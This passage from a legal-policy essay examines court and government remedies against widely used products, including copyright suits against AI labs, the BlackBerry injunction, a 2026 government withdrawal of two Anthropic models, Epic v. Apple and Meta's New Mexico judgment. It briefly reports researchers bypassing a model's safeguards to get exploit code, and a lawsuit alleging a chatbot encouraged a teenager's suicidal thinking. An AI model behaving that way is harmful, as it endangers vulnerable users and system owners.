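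Destruction is also discretionary. Samuelson lists considerations that could count against it: the lawful material in the training data, the investment in the model and the effect on the public. A court can therefore consider public dependence on a model under section 503, as it can under *eBay*. The section's clause about "other reasonable disposition" may be more useful than the power to destroy, since it arguably lets a judge restrict what a company does with a model instead of eliminating it.

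A court could more easily order a company to destroy a narrow model. If a company trained a song generator mostly on pirated recordings, and the generator did little except imitate them, it would look much more like a counterfeiter's equipment, and few people outside the music business would depend on it.

### The New York Times case and the order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contained its articles. Samuelson thought this request went further than those in the other 15 complaints she examined. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in Manhattan, let the main copyright claims proceed. The case is now grouped with other copyright suits against OpenAI. By early 2026 the court had not decided whether the training was fair use, so Stein had not needed to consider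 destruction.

Earlier in the case, on May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, which affected hundreds of millions of people. The Times suspected that some users got its articles from ChatGPT and then deleted the conversations, which would destroy evidence.

OpenAI had told users that it would normally erase deleted chats within 30 days. The order required it to keep them, including conversations about illnesses, marriages and business plans that were unrelated to newspapers. It covered consumer accounts and many businesses that used the API, although OpenAI said its Enterprise customers were not affected. Magistrate Judge Wang refused to let a user who objected join the case, and Judge Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep those it had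 already saved.

No court had found that OpenAI broke the law, and the order allowed no wind-down period. Wang could act so quickly because judges have broad power to preserve evidence and because the order left ChatGPT running. The order cost OpenAI money for storage and engineering, but the main burden fell on users who had relied on a promise about their privacy.

The episode undermines any general claim that a product is too widely used for a court to regulate. A court can change how a mass product handles data almost overnight if the product keeps working. But because the product kept working, the drawback for users was easy to overlook. Many people whose deleted chats remained in storage probably never knew, whereas a hospital that lost its software would complain at once. A narrower order, such as one to keep a random sample of chats, might have served the Times nearly as well.

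### Why a judge refused an injunction in Concord v. Anthropic

Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over the lyrics of more than 500 songs. They objected to Anthropic training on the lyrics and to Claude reproducing them for users. The two sides settled the immediate dispute over Claude's answers by agreeing that Anthropic would keep its filters in place, as TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports. That left the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction against using their lyrics to train future models.

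Judge Eumi Lee refused the publishers' request for an injunction on March 25, 2025, even though they had told her that Anthropic would not have to retrain existing models or withdraw them from the market. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* quotes her concern about the "enormous and seemingly ever-expanding scope" of the songs involved. The publishers had not told her how many songs the order would cover, or given Anthropic a workable way to check whether it was complying.

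A music publisher could make an injunction easier to obey by supplying a database of its lyrics and updating it every month. The judge could then require the lab to search new training data for matches. The search would miss some altered lyrics, but the lab could obey this order much more easily than an order never to train on a lyric.

Lee's other reason, that the publishers had not persuaded her they would suffer irreparable harm, is harder to overcome. The damage to their reputation seemed to come mostly from Claude's answers, which the parties had already dealt with. The publishers also had not shown that training reduced their fees from lyrics websites, or that money could not make up for any loss. According to Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all*, Lee thought they were asking her to "define the contours of a licensing market" before anyone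 had settled whether training was fair use.

The publishers gave up their best evidence for a broader order by accepting filters early. They probably made the right choice, since they got quick protection against the most visible copying. But a judge has less reason to interfere with training when a filter can fix more of the plaintiff's problem.

The case continued after Lee's refusal. In October 2025 she let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic is responsible when users get copyrighted lyrics from Claude (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*). In March 2026 the publishers asked her to rule on infringement without a trial. Anthropic wants a ruling in its favor on fair use, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic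 Frontier Foundation* (2026). The case tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed a hearing for October 21, 2026, with the decision still pending.

### Munich's order against OpenAI

A German court was much more willing to grant an injunction. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos". The Regional Court in Munich ruled for GEMA on November 11, 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the judges were convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this memorization was itself a reproduction under copyright law.

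Alsup had assumed the same thing about Claude and found no infringement. The outcomes differed partly because Germany has no general fair use doctrine and partly because GEMA could show that ChatGPT gave the lyrics to users.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also ordered the company to disclose information that GEMA needs to calculate its damages, which a court will set later. It did not order OpenAI to delete a model, but if a model contains the lyrics, running it on a German server could violate the order even if no user asks for them.

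To comply, OpenAI could run the affected models outside Germany and filter what German users see, buy a license from GEMA, retrain, or try to remove the lyrics by machine unlearning. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the judges recognized how hard it is to take training data out of a model, but left that problem to the provider. Releasing a newer model isn't enough on its own, because German injunctions generally also cover later violations that are the same in substance.

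For nine songs, OpenAI's cheapest option would probably be a filter and a server outside Germany, and most users would notice no change. The ruling would be far more disruptive if it extended to GEMA's whole repertoire. OpenAI might then find it cheaper to buy a license, as GEMA presumably wants, than to search its models for every song.

The court does not appear to have allowed a transition period, although German judges can grant one when an immediate ban would be unreasonably harsh. OpenAI may still have more time, because the judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells lists an appeal as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. In Germany the winner can usually enforce a judgment during an appeal if it provides security, but it may have to compensate the other side if the judgment is overturned.

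Private agreements can phase out a model gradually. Warner Music and Suno, which makes an AI song generator, settled their dispute in November 2025. They announced that Suno would introduce licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones when the new ones were ready, which protects users from a gap in service.

### London's ruling on Stable Diffusion

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted by the time of the trial that there was no evidence that training had taken place in the United Kingdom, so it dropped its original claim about the training itself.

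Getty was left arguing that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explains that the evidence showed the model's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs. The judge did find limited trademark infringement.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich judges had evidence that a language model could reproduce short, well-known texts, while Smith considered an image model that had not stored the photographs. She also interpreted the statutory phrase "infringing copy", whose meaning does not depend on what the model can be made to produce. A British court could still hold that a model containing whole song lyrics is an infringing copy.

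Whether a model is itself an infringing copy affects what a British court can order. If it is not, a lab can train it in a country with permissive rules and sell it in Britain, and a judge will have little basis in copyright law for banning it. If it is, Getty could ask for an order against supplying the model in Britain. Such an order would be less effective against Stable Diffusion, whose weights are already public, than against a model that a lab runs only on its own servers.

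Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Chambers quotes her view that this was a question "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

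## Cutting off a service people rely on: BlackBerry in 2006 and Anthropic's models in 2026

The copyright rulings so far have left the main chatbots running. Two American episodes show more about orders that would stop a service altogether. In 2006, a court hearing a patent suit threatened to shut down BlackBerry email and came close to doing so. In June 2026, the US government withdrew two Anthropic models without a court order.

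### The injunction against BlackBerry

In the early 2000s many officials, lawyers and executives read their email on BlackBerry phones. Research In Motion (RIM), a Canadian company, made the phones and ran the email service. NTP, a Virginia company that held an inventor's patents and sold no products, sued RIM for infringement and won before a jury in 2002. In 2003 Judge James Spencer, of the federal court in Richmond, awarded NTP about $53.7 million and issued an injunction. The injunction barred RIM from selling the infringing phones and software in the United States, and from providing email to new or existing users, until the last patent expired in 2012.

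Spencer stayed the injunction while RIM appealed, so nobody lost service. In 2005 the appeals court upheld part of the verdict, but it interpreted some of the patent claims differently and sent the case back for Spencer to decide how that affected the damages and the injunction. Finextra's *US Justice Department plea boosts RIM* reported that by then the two companies were also fighting over a failed $450 million settlement.

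### Telling government users from everyone else

The Justice Department intervened in November 2005 to protect the government's own phones. Stoughton of the Associated Press reported that there were up to 200,000 federal users. NTP said it did not want to cut them off, and federal patent law would have made that very hard, because a patent owner can generally claim only compensation when the government uses its patent. In January 2006 NTP agreed to exempt government workers, according to *NTP Waters Down Injunction To Shut Down BlackBerry* (Meland, 2006).

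Everyone therefore accepted the exemption in principle, but nobody knew how to carry it out. The injunction applied to RIM, which served government and private users through the same system. BetaNews' *Government Steps In on RIM-NTP Case* reported that officials complained neither company had explained how the system would recognize a government user. According to Out-Law, the department wanted 90 days for agencies to list the workers who needed protection. It later gave Spencer a list of 138 agencies, which JURIST's *DOJ asks judge to exempt government from possible BlackBerry shutdown* (2006) says included the CIA and the FBI.

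Spencer refused to hold a separate hearing on the exemption (Mark 2006, *Judge Denies Government RIM Hearing*), but he let the department speak at the main hearing on February 24. According to the Federalist Society, the department was by then asking to protect about one million people, including state and local officials, federal contractors and private first responders. *RIM, NTP and Patent Madness* (Vaughan-Nichols 2006) put BlackBerry's US business users at three million, so the exemption might have covered a quarter to a third of the people the injunction was supposed to affect.

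The group grew because a list limited to federal employees would have left out people they work with. A federal emergency manager, for example, needs to reach the county sheriff and the ambulance company. If a judge exempted hospitals from an order against an AI model, the insurers, laboratories and billing companies that exchange work with those hospitals would probably soon ask to be exempted too.

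### What the threat achieved

RIM settled on March 3, 2006, before Spencer had decided whether to impose the injunction. It paid $612.5 million, $162.5 million more than the failed settlement and over 11 times the 2003 award. Comparing the payment with the award exaggerates the effect of the threatened injunction, because the award covered only past infringement, while the settlement also paid for a license.

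Still, if only money had been at stake, RIM would have had reasons to refuse to settle. The Patent Office was re-examining NTP's patents and had begun to reject them, and RIM had announced replacement software that it said would not infringe them. But customers would have had to install the software, and the court might have issued an injunction before the Patent Office finished.

NTP probably helped its case by promising to spare government users. The promise took the most sympathetic users out of the argument about the public interest, while RIM's business customers still risked losing service. A plaintiff suing a frontier lab could do the same by offering to exempt hospitals at the start.

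The threat also depended heavily on its timing. About ten weeks after RIM paid, the Supreme Court decided *eBay*, which ended near-automatic injunctions for patent owners. NTP made no product and wanted a license fee, so under *eBay* a judge could easily have decided that money was enough. A similar plaintiff would have less leverage over a frontier lab today, unless it could also claim damages on the scale that led Anthropic to settle with the authors.

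BlackBerry users kept their email throughout, so the case never tested whether the exemption would have worked.

### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of organizations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the government. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a license to supply either model abroad or to any foreign person in the United States.

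The executive branch issued this directive without a judge ordering it or hearing Anthropic's side first. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Under Rule 65, a judge can normally restrain a company without notice for only 14 days, but the models were unavailable for 19.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that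 the model should stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their defenses. Anthropic's tests are fairly persuasive about this one technique, but the company had an obvious interest in the result.

The order covered only foreign nationals. But it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the company switched both models off for everyone. RIM would have had the same trouble 20 years earlier, because the order in its case also depended on a fact about each user that the company had never needed to record.

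Simon Willison, a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The first failure came at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the letter (Willison, 2026). A lab can therefore withdraw a model worldwide in an evening. It would struggle to argue in court that an order to do so would be technically impossible to follow, though it could still argue that the order is harmful.

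Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models.

The partial return on June 26 suggests that a carve-out is much easier to implement if the order names the organizations that keep access than if it describes a type of person. Anthropic could not sort its general users by nationality in an evening, but within two weeks it could serve a short list of approved organizations.

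### What customers lost and what they used instead

Anthropic left its other models running, and Willison received an error message with instructions to use one of them, Opus 4.8. For most users, Opus 4.8 was an acceptable replacement for Fable 5, which they had had for three days. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* assessed the immediate impact as limited for this reason. Anthropic protested that the government had recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the number of people who had the model is little evidence of how much they depended on it.

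Gartner, which advises companies on technology, warned its clients not to accept the automatic switch to an older Claude model for every task. It recommended sorting tasks by risk, moving some to an approved model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and pausing those for which lower quality or different safety behavior would be unacceptable. Where a company had chosen the newer model for abilities that other models lacked, Gartner expected the work to go back to people.

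That was mostly a problem for security teams. A former US cyber official told Bloomberg Government that many companies had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems before attackers could (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Two days after the cutoff, more than 100 technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to reverse it because it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

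The license requirement was aimed at foreigners, but it also disrupted the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts were told they would lose Mythos 5, though the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions.

Some organizations kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. About 200 had received it, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Dragos, an industrial security company, and Cisco confirmed that they still had it, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* suggests that the order probably did not cover the older version, and adds that JPMorgan Chase cut off its staff in Hong Kong. A bank knows where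 its employees work, so it can restrict their access by location, which Anthropic could not do. But the order was about nationality, and location is a poor substitute for it.

Fable 5 came back with a new filter. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, told businesses to expect it to block harmless coding requests more often, and those requests would then go to Opus 4.8. A company that had tested its software on the June 9 version therefore had a reason to test it again in July. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer for it.

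There is some evidence that customers moved to competitors. On July 12, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was "winning users simply due to the uncertainty" about access to Fable. This was one observer's impression, and part of the uncertainty was about whether Anthropic would keep Fable in its subscription plans. None of these accounts includes a figure for the cost of switching. The cheapest precaution was probably to write a second model into the contract, as an entrepreneur recommended to McCann.

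### Whether the government now licenses models

President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 setting up a voluntary review system for the most capable models. As HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains, the government can examine a model for up to 30 days, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic. According to Stratfor, OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations the government had vetted.

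The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. It says the administration reportedly finalized the details in early August but declined to publish them. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that this leaves open basic questions, including which models the framework covers and whether labs may share models with foreign governments.

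"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the pressure on labs, because a lab that declines a voluntary review now knows that the government can withdraw its model days after launch. But an actual licensing law would normally publish its criteria and let rejected companies appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the June action as arbitrary and adds that acting after a release disrupts customers everywhere. The government could reply that it had asked for a pause first. Even so, a published review process before launch would have spared customers most of that disruption, much as an early injunction would have been easier on OpenAI's investors than unwinding the restructuring later.

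### The federal ban on Claude

Anthropic had faced a slower cutoff earlier in the year. It refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and on February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Most were to stop immediately, but the Defense Department and some others had six months. The Defense Department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a company's products in defense work.

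The six months are informative because the administration was angry with Anthropic and had a strong motive to demand a fast exit, yet still thought the agencies that used Claude most heavily needed that long to replace it.

Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the ban and the designation. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public statements and that Anthropic faced irreparable harm to its business and reputation. She thought the injunction would do the government little harm because it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left officials free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

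The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation directly in the D.C. Circuit. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they gave more weight to the risk of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. In June, Axios still described Anthropic as on a Pentagon blacklist.

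Both courts weighed the interests of a supplier that wanted to keep a customer, so neither ruling shows how a judge would treat customers who wanted to keep a supplier. But the rulings do show that much depends on what the judge thinks an order would force someone to do. Lin thought an order would leave the Pentagon free to choose, while the appeals judges thought one would interfere with military purchasing.

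Meanwhile, the government still wanted the product. In April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported talks about using Mythos Preview across the government. eWeek's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* relayed reports that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was already using it to scan its own systems. The government had also wanted an exception for itself in the BlackBerry case. A judge should expect requests for exceptions and ask public agencies for the same evidence as anyone else.

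### Analysis: how replaceable a frontier model is

Connecting to another model often takes only a few lines of code, and many companies already use software that can switch between suppliers. Repeating the tests with the new model takes longer, and a few difficult tasks can delay the whole move.

Suppose a bank uses a model for 40 tasks. When it switches to a substitute, 30 work at the first attempt, eight need new instructions and a month of testing, and two depend on something the substitute does badly. After five weeks the bank has moved 95% of its tasks, but if one of the remaining two is spotting fraudulent payments, it may still suffer serious losses or have to hire people to check payments. A judge should therefore ask about the tasks that are hardest to move rather than the average task.

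Approvals may take even longer, and not only at government agencies. A hospital may need to review how a new supplier handles patients' records, and a court deadline often can't speed up that review. After the June cutoff, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of their AI users, a question they would still face if they switched to another American lab.

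Competitors' spare capacity is the hardest thing to judge from outside. OpenAI temporarily lifted a usage limit for its paying subscribers in July, which suggests that it had some spare computing power. But Anthropic's customers still had access to Opus 4.8, so OpenAI never had to take them all on. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let many subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on it. If labs ration their own best models in normal conditions, they may not be able to take on a large competitor's customers at short notice.

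The June withdrawal was an easy test because the model was new, an older one from the same supplier remained available through the same connection and contract, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. It is good evidence that a court could order a lab to withdraw one model if another remains, but it shows little about an order against every model a lab sells. The Pentagon's six months are a better guide to that kind of order, although the figure was chosen for political reasons rather than measured.

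A lab that argues its model is irreplaceable may also have to explain its own earlier statements. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing out that other companies' models could do what the Amazon researchers had made it do. Anthropic also described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both statements can be true, because the first was about a few simple flaws. But a plaintiff would quote the first to show that customers have alternatives, and the lab would need evidence about particular tasks to respond.

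### An invented order with a wind-down period

Suppose a court finds that a lab unlawfully trained its main model on confidential medical records, and that the only adequate remedy is to withdraw the model. The lab sells other models that did not use the records. On March 1, 2027, the judge enters this order:

| Date | Users | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | New customers | The lab stops selling the model to anyone who does not already use it. |
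| March 15, 2027 | All existing customers | The lab tells them the dates below. Cloud providers that resell the model must tell their own customers within a week. |
| April 30, 2027 | People who use the consumer app | The app changes to another model and keeps their saved conversations. |
| August 31, 2027 | Businesses and government agencies | Access ends, except for the users in the next row. |
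| February 29, 2028 | Hospitals, emergency dispatchers, and power and water utilities on a list approved by the judge | Access ends. The judge can extend it once, by three months. |

To get on the list, an organization must apply by May 31, 2027. It must name the task, describe the substitutes it has tried and say when it expects to finish switching. The lab gives each approved organization a separate access key, and a special master checks a sample of the keys every month to see whether anyone is using them for other work.

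The lab knows which accounts hold the keys, so it does not have to guess who its users are, as RIM and Anthropic would have had to. The order could still fail in several places. A small hospital may use the model without knowing it, inside scheduling software from a company that buys access from a cloud provider. If either business fails to pass on the notice, the hospital will miss the May deadline and find out on August 31. To find such users, the judge could require a brief, announced interruption on a quiet morning in June, with staff standing by, though this would carry some risk for a hospital.

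The list of exemptions might also grow until it covers most of the lab's revenue. A bank can plausibly say that payments are as essential as electricity. The court could require every applicant to show that it tested a substitute and the substitute failed. That would keep out some applicants, but they have little reason to test hard. They would have more reason if exempt users paid a fee that rose every month and went to the patients whose records the lab took. The judge might have to waive the fee for public hospitals, which could otherwise end up paying it out of their budgets for care.

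An appeal could disrupt the order's schedule. If a higher court stays the order in April, many customers will stop preparing, and if it lifts the stay in September, the August deadline will already have passed. The order should therefore count only the days it is in force toward the deadline. The appeals court could also leave the notices and testing in place while it pauses the withdrawal, though customers would then spend money on a move they might never have to make.

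Nothing in the table makes competitors buy more computers, either. If most businesses wait until late August, they will all look for capacity in the same week. The judge could give the largest customers earlier dates, spread over the summer, and make the lab report every month how many have moved. But if the July report shows that few have, the judge will have to either cut off businesses that ignored the warnings or grant an extension they may have been counting on from the start.

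## Orders to change how a product works: Epic v. Apple and the chatbot injury suits

Judges seldom take a widely used product off the market. Much more often, they order the company to change it. This spares users most of the disruption, but it leaves the redesign to the company that broke the law, which may have strong incentives to do it badly. Apple did its redesign badly after losing to Epic Games.

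### Apple's answer to the 2021 injunction

Epic makes the video game Fortnite. Apple required developers who sold digital goods in iPhone apps to use its payment system, usually kept 30% of the price, and forbade them to tell users inside the app about other ways to pay. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over Musk's suit against OpenAI, rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims. But she found that the ban on mentioning other ways to pay broke California's unfair competition law. Her order required Apple to let developers add buttons and links that led customers elsewhere, but it did not mention commissions.

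Apple obtained a stay, lost its appeal in 2023, and had to comply once the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. It published new rules the same day. Developers could add a link, but Apple would take 27% of whatever a customer bought within seven days of following it. Developers also had to pay a card processor, so a link usually saved them nothing. Apple required a plain link instead of a button, and showed users a full-screen warning before they left the app. By May 2024, 34 of roughly 136,000 developers had applied to use links.

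Epic asked Gonzalez Rogers to enforce the injunction in March 2024. She doubted the business reasons Apple's witnesses gave for the fee and ordered the company to hand over internal documents. Apple withheld many of them, claiming they were confidential legal advice, but later dropped a large share of those claims. The documents showed that managers had worked out how much inconvenience would make links unattractive. Gonzalez Rogers also found that a senior executive had given false testimony, according to A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Finds Willful Violation Of Injunction By Apple* (2025).

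On April 30, 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that Apple had willfully violated the injunction. Fortune reported that she ordered Apple to stop charging commissions on purchases made outside its store. She also barred Apple from dictating how links to those purchases look. She ordered Apple to pay Epic's legal fees for the dispute and asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt charges. Apple told MacRumors (2025) that it would comply and appeal.

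The finding came 15 months after Apple published its rules and more than three and a half years after the injunction. Under the stricter terms, Spotify and Amazon's Kindle app added links within days, and Fortnite was back in the US App Store that May. The problem was therefore mostly the wording of Gonzalez Rogers's first order, which left Apple free to set the price and design of a link.

In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but not the permanent ban on commissions. A judge may use civil contempt to make a company obey or to compensate the other side, but not to punish the company, and the appeals judges thought the permanent ban was a punishment. They sent the case back so that Gonzalez Rogers could consider a fee based on Apple's costs of handling links and some payment for its technology. Apple may therefore end up with a fee it could have honestly proposed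 in 2024, after collecting its usual commissions for 15 months. The legal fees and the threat of prosecution probably deter a company of Apple's size only slightly.

A frontier lab could do much the same. If a judge ordered it to let users move their saved conversations to a competing chatbot, the lab could offer an export that takes three days, produces a file no competitor can read, and begins with a warning about privacy. None of this would clearly break the order. A better order would specify the result, such as requiring that a competitor be able to import at least 95% of a user's conversations within an hour and that the lab charge nothing. The judge could also require the lab to show its design to the plaintiff before launch and to keep the documents in which staff compared alternatives, since Apple's own documents were the main evidence against it.

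### Facebook's two orders

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep their information private and then shared it. It agreed not to mislead users again, to run a privacy program, and to have an outside assessor review the program every two years for 20 years. One review covered the period when Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data, and the assessor reported that Facebook's controls were working.

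The FTC accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. It also had to set up a privacy committee on its board, which the FTC's majority said would limit Mark Zuckerberg's ability "to make privacy decisions unilaterally". In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had not fully complied with the newer terms either, and proposed stricter ones. Meta disputed the allegation.

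The 2012 order was weak because the assessor mainly checked whether Facebook had a privacy program, and a company can have one and still leak data. Compliance reports of this kind tend to become formulaic, according to *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a guide for courts and litigants from the Knight-Georgetown Institute and two other organizations. The guide reviews nearly 100 earlier remedies and leaves one of the most common, annual staff training, off its recommendations because nobody has shown that it changes how companies design products.

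Apple was also being watched by Epic, which knew within a day what the new rules would cost developers and could afford to go back to court. Facebook's users couldn't see what outside apps did with their data. An order requiring a lab to open its model to competitors would resemble Apple's case, because the competitors would complain if the lab didn't comply. An order to make a chatbot safer would be more like Facebook's, because people outside the lab would rarely notice if a filter became weaker. The judge would need someone to test the chatbot.

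### What New Mexico won from Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled young users about the risks. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in all. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three weeks of evidence, without a jury, on whether Meta had also created a public nuisance, a condition that injures the health or safety of a whole community. On August 6 he ruled that it had, in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

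New Mexico first asked for $3.7 billion to repair the harm (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). By June it was asking for $953 million (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*). It also wanted changes to the product, and *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (KVIA, 2026) lists some of them.

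| What the state wanted | What the judge decided |
|---|---|
| A fund for treatment, screening and education | $567 million, to spend over five years |
| A limit of 90 hours a month for minors | Granted, for Facebook and Instagram together |
| No notifications to minors during school and at night | Granted, except for messages from contacts and urgent alerts |
| No autoplay | Refused |
| Changes to the recommendation algorithms | Refused |
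| No encryption that hides messages from Meta itself | Refused for Facebook; Instagram had already dropped it and may not bring it back for now |
| An independent child safety monitor | Refused |

Biedscheid compared Meta to a factory whose pollution a court should reduce without closing the factory. Meta had warned that it might leave New Mexico if he imposed impractical duties (DRG News, 2026). He said the decision "does not seek to close or demolish Meta's platforms" (MLex, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million to fund mental health remedies*, 2026).

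He agreed that autoplay, endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations help make the apps addictive for teenagers. But he thought that restricting them would probably conflict with free speech law, and he worried that only Meta was before him. YouTube and TikTok use the same features, so a strict order might have sent teenagers there without making them safer. He hesitated because users could switch too easily, whereas a judge may hesitate to restrict a product that hospitals cannot replace because its users would suffer. A lab with many competitors could use the same argument against an order to make its chatbot less engaging.

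Many of the measures he did order came from Meta's own proposals. He called its plan for checking ages "far from ideal or sufficient" but adopted it, partly because a federal children's privacy law limits what data a website can collect from anyone under 13. Meta must ask users it believes are under 13 for proof of age and mark their accounts for deletion if they do not provide it within 30 days.

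The 90-hour monthly limit averages three hours a day. Evidence at trial showed that the heaviest 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours a month, so the limit should affect them substantially but have little effect on most others. Compliance is also easy to check because Meta already measures time spent.

Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). At that rate, it earns the combined $942 million of the jury's penalty and the fund in less than six days. The changes to the product may therefore matter more, but they will take time. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) noted in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that Meta had no deadline for most of them and planned to appeal. The five-year term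 stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

Biedscheid refused to appoint a monitor because the state's plan would have let the monitor choose what to measure and what counted as good enough. Instead, he tried to write requirements the state could check itself. Meta must file a public progress report every six months, and Biedscheid may still appoint a monitor or special master for any requirement that keeps causing disputes.

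The judge was right to reject such a loose plan, but parts of his own order are hard to measure. Meta must raise its rate of detecting new images of child sexual abuse by at least 5% over the term. Nobody knows how many images go undetected, so the rate has no clear denominator. Meta also reports its own starting rate, and a low one would make the target easier to reach. An independent tester could have planted harmless marked files and counted how many Meta's systems found.

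### The chatbot suits

The First Judicial District Court judgment also requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualized conversations between its AI chatbots and users under 18. Judge Biedscheid set no test for compliance and no acceptable failure rate. Under a literal reading, even one such conversation in a million would violate the order. In practice, the attorney general will have to decide how many violations justify going to court.

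Families who have sued chatbot makers have asked for more detailed orders. Megan Garcia brought the first of these cases in 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She sued Google and Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case go ahead. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

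By then, Character.AI had already stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, a change it made in November 2025. Regulators have occasionally obtained similar restrictions. *Remedies for Tech-Related Harms* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an order that permanently barred the maker of an anonymous messaging app from selling it to minors. But few judges would have imposed such a broad ban on Character.AI before a trial.

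In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over several months before his death. They want damages and an order that would make OpenAI:

- verify users' ages and give parents controls over children's accounts
- end conversations automatically when users discuss self-harm or suicide methods
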